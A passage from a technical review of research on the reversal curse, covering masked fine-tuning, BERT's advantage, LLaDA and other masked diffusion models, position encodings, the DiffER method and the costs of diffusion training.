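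When Pan and colleagues replaced the masked copy with random tokens, accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning, so varying the prompt is not enough. They also found that fixed masking rates of 50% and 75% worked as well as a random rate on the celebrities, while at 0% the model could copy the text and learned nothing. A varying rate therefore seems less important in fine-tuning than in pre-training, provided the fixed rate is high enough to hide whole entities fairly often.

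Pan and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets are small and simple. Each score also comes from the point in training where accuracy on the test questions was highest, which somewhat inflates every method's score. Coda-Forno and colleagues had less success with masked fine-tuning. Their Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights reversed 45.0% of the held-out celebrity facts and 16.7% of the nonsense comparisons. BERT, with under a tenth as many weights, reversed 86.4% and 60.2%. BERT used a fixed masking rate of 15%, so a low rate can be enough when the entities are short and training is long.

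BERT's advantage may come from its bidirectional attention. *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar advantage on WikiDYK, a benchmark of new Wikipedia facts. A bidirectional model with 770 million weights answered 46.1% of the basic recall questions, while a Llama model ten times its size, trained on the same fill-in-the-blank task, answered 16.1%.

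### One memory of a fact, or two?

Masking would be a deeper cure than reversed text if it made a model store "A is B" as a single fact that it could retrieve in either direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this by allowing masks anywhere except on A. The models saw A in every example and used it to predict B, but they never had to produce A without seeing it. Reverse accuracy dropped to 0% for both BERT-style training and masked fine-tuning on all three datasets where the test made sense.

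In the opposite experiment, where B was never masked, a BERT-style model could not answer the *forward* question, although it had read the complete sentence many times. Seeing an entity is evidently not enough for a model to learn to produce it. Like reverse training, masked training thus gives the model practice at getting from B to A for each particular fact, but it does so through the objective instead of the text.

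Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a shared memory inside the models. They recorded the internal state just before the model answered the forward question and just before it answered the reverse. If both questions retrieved the same stored fact, the two states should be fairly similar, but they were far apart.

Even if a fact's forward and reverse states are far apart, the same step could still lead from one to the other for every fact. To check, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the reverse state from the forward state and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the result from the difference between the states of two separate facts. After masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish a fact's reverse from an unrelated fact. In BERT, it mainly confused the reverse with other facts about the same source entity. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the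 models store the two directions as separate entries.

The probes cannot establish this, though it is plausible. A linear probe detects only straight-line patterns, so the models could still link the two directions in a more complicated way, as Coda-Forno and colleagues point out. The probes also use the state just before the answer, when the model is about to write B in one case and A in the other. Those states would probably differ even if both answers drew on a shared memory earlier in the network. The experiment with the masks is stronger evidence because it changes the training and measures what the model can then do.

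Two other approaches aim for one shared representation. Wang and Sun trained a model to predict the internal representation of the next entity instead of its name. This let the model reverse unseen facts, a task on which standard transformers scored 0%, but the designer had to specify where each entity was in the text. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented families using next-token prediction and strong weight decay. In some runs, the models inferred the missing parents almost perfectly and represented each relation as a matrix whose transpose gave the inverse relation. Other runs with the same settings failed. The experiment also didn't test reversal alone, because the models could have worked out the missing parents by chaining other family facts.

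## Do masked diffusion language models avoid it?

Masked diffusion models are trained only to fill in hidden tokens, so they predict in every direction throughout training. They are much less prone to the reversal curse than autoregressive models. But they still tend to recall facts less well in reverse, and on one set of facts a diffusion model failed almost completely.

### How LLaDA learns and writes

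The best-known masked diffusion model is LLaDA. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe how they trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. As in Kitouni and colleagues' uniform-rate training, each text gets its own random masking rate, t, and the model restores the hidden tokens. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L = −E[ (1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | xₜ) ], summed over the hidden positions i

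Here xₜ is the masked text, xᵢ is the original token at position i, and E is the average over texts, rates and masks. The factor 1/t stops heavily masked examples from dominating. In a ten-token text, a masking rate of 0.2 hides two tokens on average and gives each a weight of 5. A rate of 0.8 hides eight on average and gives each a weight of 1.25, so the total weight averages 10 in both cases. This weighting makes random masking equivalent to training on every prediction order.

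LLaDA was then fine-tuned on 4.5 million prompt-response pairs, with masks applied only to the responses. This stage trains the model to predict answers from questions, but not questions from answers.

To generate text, LLaDA starts with the prompt followed by a row of masks, whose number the user chooses. At each step it predicts every masked token, keeps the predictions to which it assigns the highest probability, and masks the others again. If it generates a 64-token answer in 16 steps, it keeps about four new tokens per step, which can be anywhere in the answer. Using fewer steps saves time but can lower the quality.

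### The poem test

Nie and colleagues tested reversal on 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems. Given one line, the model had to write the next line (forward) or the previous one (reverse), without fine-tuning for the task.

| Model | Forward | Reverse | Reverse as a share of forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 75.9% | 38.0% | 50% |
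| LLaDA, 8 billion weights | 51.8% | 45.6% | 88% |

These figures come from the latest version of the paper. An earlier version reported 48.8% forward and 42.4% in reverse for LLaDA, about the same gap.

Nie and colleagues' conclusion that LLaDA "effectively breaks the reversal curse" is stronger than this test supports. LLaDA's gap between the two directions is 31.7 points smaller than Qwen's, but 24.1 of those points come from LLaDA's lower forward score and only 7.6 from better reverse recall. That 7.6-point lead, about 38 poems, has a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so it is probably real but may be small.

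Still, LLaDA's low forward score doesn't fully explain the small gap between its forward and reverse scores. If Qwen knew fewer poems and both its scores fell proportionally until its forward score matched LLaDA's, its reverse score would be about 26%, well below LLaDA's 45.6%.

The models' training data also differ. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, almost eight times as many as LLaDA, and only about 11% of LLaDA's data was Chinese. The datasets may contain different amounts of text that puts a poem's second line before its first, such as school exercises. Nie and colleagues trained autoregressive models on LLaDA's data for other benchmarks, but their poem results don't include those models, which would have allowed a much cleaner comparison.

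### The same fine-tuning for both kinds of model

Training both kinds of model on the same new facts gives better evidence. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues fine-tuned two diffusion models and three autoregressive ones on facts stated in only one order. The first column below shows how accurately each model named a celebrity when given a parent, after training on facts that went from celebrity to parent. The other two columns show results for T-REx, a dataset of facts about entities and their relations.

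| Model | Celebrities, reverse | T-REx, forward | T-REx, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, 8 billion weights (diffusion) | 43.7% | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream, 7 billion weights (diffusion) | 54.0% | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 6.9% | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 1.4% | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion weights | 1.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

The diffusion models did much better than the autoregressive models, which matches Pan and colleagues' results for LLaDA on invented facts. These celebrities are real, so some of the answers may have been in the pre-training data, but that also applies to the autoregressive models, which mostly failed.

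Dream's developers built it from an autoregressive model. Jeon and colleagues suggest that it may have kept some left-to-right bias, which could explain its weaker result on T-REx. But Dream beat LLaDA on the celebrities, so this can't be the full explanation.

### Why the practice carries over to a new word order

The usual explanation for this advantage is that masking trains the model to predict A from B. Jeon and colleagues point out that this explanation is incomplete. From the sentence "A is B", a masked model is trained to fill in "[M] is B", where the clue is to the right of the mask. The reverse question is "B is [M]", where the clue is to the left. The training objective doesn't imply that learning the first should help with the second.

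Their explanation is for a one-layer model, and it builds on the table of weights Y from Zhu and colleagues' theory. As before, the row is the entity in the prompt and the column is the possible answer. (Jeon and colleagues write the two indices the other way round.) Take their example, "Power is Knowledge". When training hides the first word, Knowledge adds this amount to the score for Power:

attention from position 1 to position 3 × Y[Knowledge, Power]

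In the reverse question, "Knowledge is [M]", it adds

attention from position 3 to position 1 × Y[Knowledge, Power]

The second factor, the stored evidence, is the same in both, since only the attention depends on position. Training on "[M] is Knowledge" raises Y[Knowledge, Power] and lowers the other entries in that row. Answering the reverse question correctly requires the same change, so a small training step on one also reduces the error on the other, at least when considering only the table.

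As a made-up example, suppose training has raised Y[Knowledge, Power] to 8, while the scores of the other 99 words in a small vocabulary stay at zero. If the mask puts 70% of its attention on Knowledge in the training order, Power gets a score of 5.6 and a probability of 73%. If the attention drops to 40% in the reverse order, the score is 3.2 and the probability is 20%, still far above the 1% chance of a random guess.

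In an autoregressive model, as Zhu and colleagues showed, the Knowledge row would never change.

This theory fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' evidence that masked models store a fact's two directions separately. The entry Y[Knowledge, Power] helps with any question that gives Knowledge and asks for Power, in whatever order the words appear. A question that gives Power and asks for Knowledge uses a different entry, which the model has to learn by predicting Knowledge.

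How well the practice carries over depends on how the model represents position:

- Absolute encoding adds a position signal to each token, so the stored evidence itself varies with position.
- RoPE, which LLaDA uses, rotates the vectors that determine attention by an angle that depends on how far apart two tokens are and which comes first. Jeon and colleagues prove that attention in the two orders is positively correlated on average, but only under assumptions that real models may not meet.
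- ALiBi leaves the part of the attention score that depends on the words unchanged and simply adds an amount for distance. The scores in the two orders are therefore perfectly correlated.

Jeon and colleagues tested this with one-layer models on short sequences that contained one pair of letters, such as d and D, and zeros everywhere else. In training, d always came before D. The diffusion models then had to recover d from D, with D placed either after d, as in training, or before it.

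| Position encoding | Usual order, length 10 | Reverse order, length 10 | Reverse order, length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 98.3% | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

Across lengths from 10 to 40, the RoPE model scored between 34% and 56% in reverse. A one-layer autoregressive model learned the training order almost perfectly but scored 0% in reverse at every length.

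The ranking fits the theory well, but it doesn't mean ALiBi is the best choice for a language model. Perfect transfer would be a flaw for one-way relations such as "likes". The theory explains how evidence from one word order carries over to another, but not how a model learns which relations can be reversed or that the inverse of "parent" is "child". Since Coda-Forno and colleagues' masked models never confused a comparison with its opposite, larger models must be doing something the one-layer theory doesn't cover.

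In LLaDA itself, Jeon and colleagues found the signs their theory predicts. During fine-tuning on one order, attention in the two orders stayed positively correlated, and the weight changes that would improve one order tended to improve the other. The probability of the right answer to the reverse question rose steadily but stayed lower than for the forward question. Dream showed the same signs more weakly. These measurements are consistent with the theory but don't establish it for large models, because the experiment that changed the position encoding used only one layer.

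### The case that the curse remains

He, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiffER* that diffusion models still have the reversal curse. They trained LLaDA on 1,513 facts about real people and their parents. In the first stage, the model learned statements such as "A's parent is B", with masks anywhere in the sentence. In the second, it learned to answer one form of question, "A's parent is whom?", with masks only on the answer. The table shows its results on four questions, with and without the remedies described below, which together make up the DiffER method.

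| Question | Correct answer | LLaDA | LLaDA with DiffER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.00% | 97.75% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.45% | 28.08% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.73% | 49.83% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.92% | 26.31% |

LLaDA scores 46.73% on "Who is B's child?", close to the 43.7% that Jeon and colleagues measured in the same direction. The two papers differ mainly in their choice of comparison. The score is high compared with the few percent an autoregressive model gets, but low compared with LLaDA's own 92% in the forward direction.

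He and colleagues name three causes. The first is that the model splits up entities. Random masking often hides only part of a name, and LLaDA may write a name over several steps, so it can produce a garbled one, such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for Charles Schermerhorn. They attribute 27% of the errors to this. The second is that the data contain the facts in only one order. The third is that the data contain too little information about how relations connect, for example that "parent" and "child" are inverses.

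However, the direction of the question explains only part of the drop. "Whose child is A?" asks for the parent, as the training question "Who is A's parent?" did, yet accuracy falls as far as it does for "Whose parent is B?". The model does better on "Who is B's child?", which reverses the fact but keeps the form of the training question. Much of the failure seems to come from the wording, perhaps because the model went through the same form of question 50 times in fine-tuning.

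The second stage may also have weakened the reverse direction, because it never trained the model to predict A. Coda-Forno and colleagues found this training essential, and the model received it only in the first stage, which went through the data just three times.

DiffER addresses each cause. It uses whole-entity masking, which hides all of a name if random masking hides any part of it. To balance the data, it adds reversed statements and questions for 200 of the facts. For another 200 facts, it adds sentences such as "A's parent is B. Therefore, A is B's [MASK]", where the model has to fill in "child".

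The gains on reversed questions are small. On "Who is B's child?", whole-entity masking alone added 2.1 points, the reversed statements 1.1 and the relation sentences 2.4. Judging by the percentages, the test covered all 1,513 facts, including the 200 that the model had also seen in reverse. If so, the reversed statements led to only about 16 more correct answers, which could all be among those 200, so there is no sign that they taught the model to reverse other facts.

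The results were far worse on 1,697 facts about companies and their chief executives. After learning to name a company's chief executive, LLaDA did so correctly 83.74% of the time, but it named the company from the executive in fewer than 0.4% of cases. DiffER raised the second figure only to just under 3%. He and colleagues attribute the low scores to imbalanced data. But the model may instead have almost stopped answering with companies after so much training on answers that were people's names. That would matter less for facts about parents and children, where every answer is a person's name. Chaudhry and colleagues' control, which also trains the model to write the names it will need, could show which explanation is right.

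Editing a single fact in a diffusion model also fails to carry over to the reverse question. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) edited facts by altering weights in LLaDA's early layers. Editing only the forward direction barely changed reverse accuracy, from 22.4% to 22.5%. Reverse accuracy reached 63.2% when they also edited the reverse direction, using several partly masked versions of the statement.

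They found that LLaDA's first layer mixes the wording of the relation into the representation of whichever entity is visible, and the next few layers use the result to look up the fact. The lookup therefore depends on both the wording and the direction of the question. This may be why He and colleagues' model did poorly on reworded questions as well as reversed ones.

### Costs and present standing

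When there is enough text that none has to be repeated in training, a masked diffusion model can need up to 16 times as much compute as an autoregressive one to predict text equally well, according to earlier studies re-examined in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Nie and colleagues answer that how well a model predicts text is only indirectly related to how useful it is, and that a diffusion model's loss gives only a bound on how well it predicts. On six benchmarks, LLaDA roughly matched autoregressive models trained on the same data with similar compute. The factor of 16 therefore probably overstates the extra compute needed in practice.

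Diffusion models can outperform autoregressive models when text is scarce. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 200 models on between 25 and 100 million distinct tokens, going through the same text up to 800 times. The autoregressive models did better at first but then began to overfit, getting worse at predicting new text. The diffusion models kept improving and overtook them. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model had gone through the data 50 times and the best diffusion model 500 times. Diffusion training hides different tokens on each pass, so the model gets new prediction tasks from the same text. The models were fairly small and the datasets tiny by commercial standards, but the result matters for specialist fields with little text.

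LLaDA also generates text more slowly, because it cannot use KV caching, the main shortcut that autoregressive models rely on. In an autoregressive model, later tokens never affect the internal representations of earlier ones, so the model can store those representations and reuse them for every new token. In LLaDA, each newly filled position can change the representations of all the others, so the model has to process the whole text again at every step. Filling several positions per step recovers some of the lost speed.

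LLaDA did well on general benchmarks for the amount of text it was trained on. It scored 65.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 65.4%, and Qwen2.5 scored 74.2%. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that diffusion models trained from scratch still lag behind the best autoregressive models, and attributes the gap largely to less training data and less mature software.

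Bie and colleagues therefore started from existing autoregressive models and converted them into diffusion models with 16 billion and 100 billion weights. Each model at first predicted one token at a time. They then gradually enlarged the block of tokens it filled in together, until one block covered a whole text of 4,096 tokens. After long training at that size, they shrank the blocks again, for example to 32 tokens. The finished model writes the blocks from left to right but can fill in the tokens within a block in any order. It can therefore store and reuse its work on completed blocks, which solves most of the caching problem. Bie and colleagues describe the models' performance as superior, though much of the models' knowledge presumably comes from the original next-token training.

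Returning to small blocks could bring back some of the reversal curse. In the last stage of training, the model predicts each block only from that block and the ones before it. If a fact's two entities fall in different blocks, the model is again trained only in the forward direction. The long middle stage trains both directions, but a developer who later adds new facts with small blocks would have to check that the model can still reverse them.
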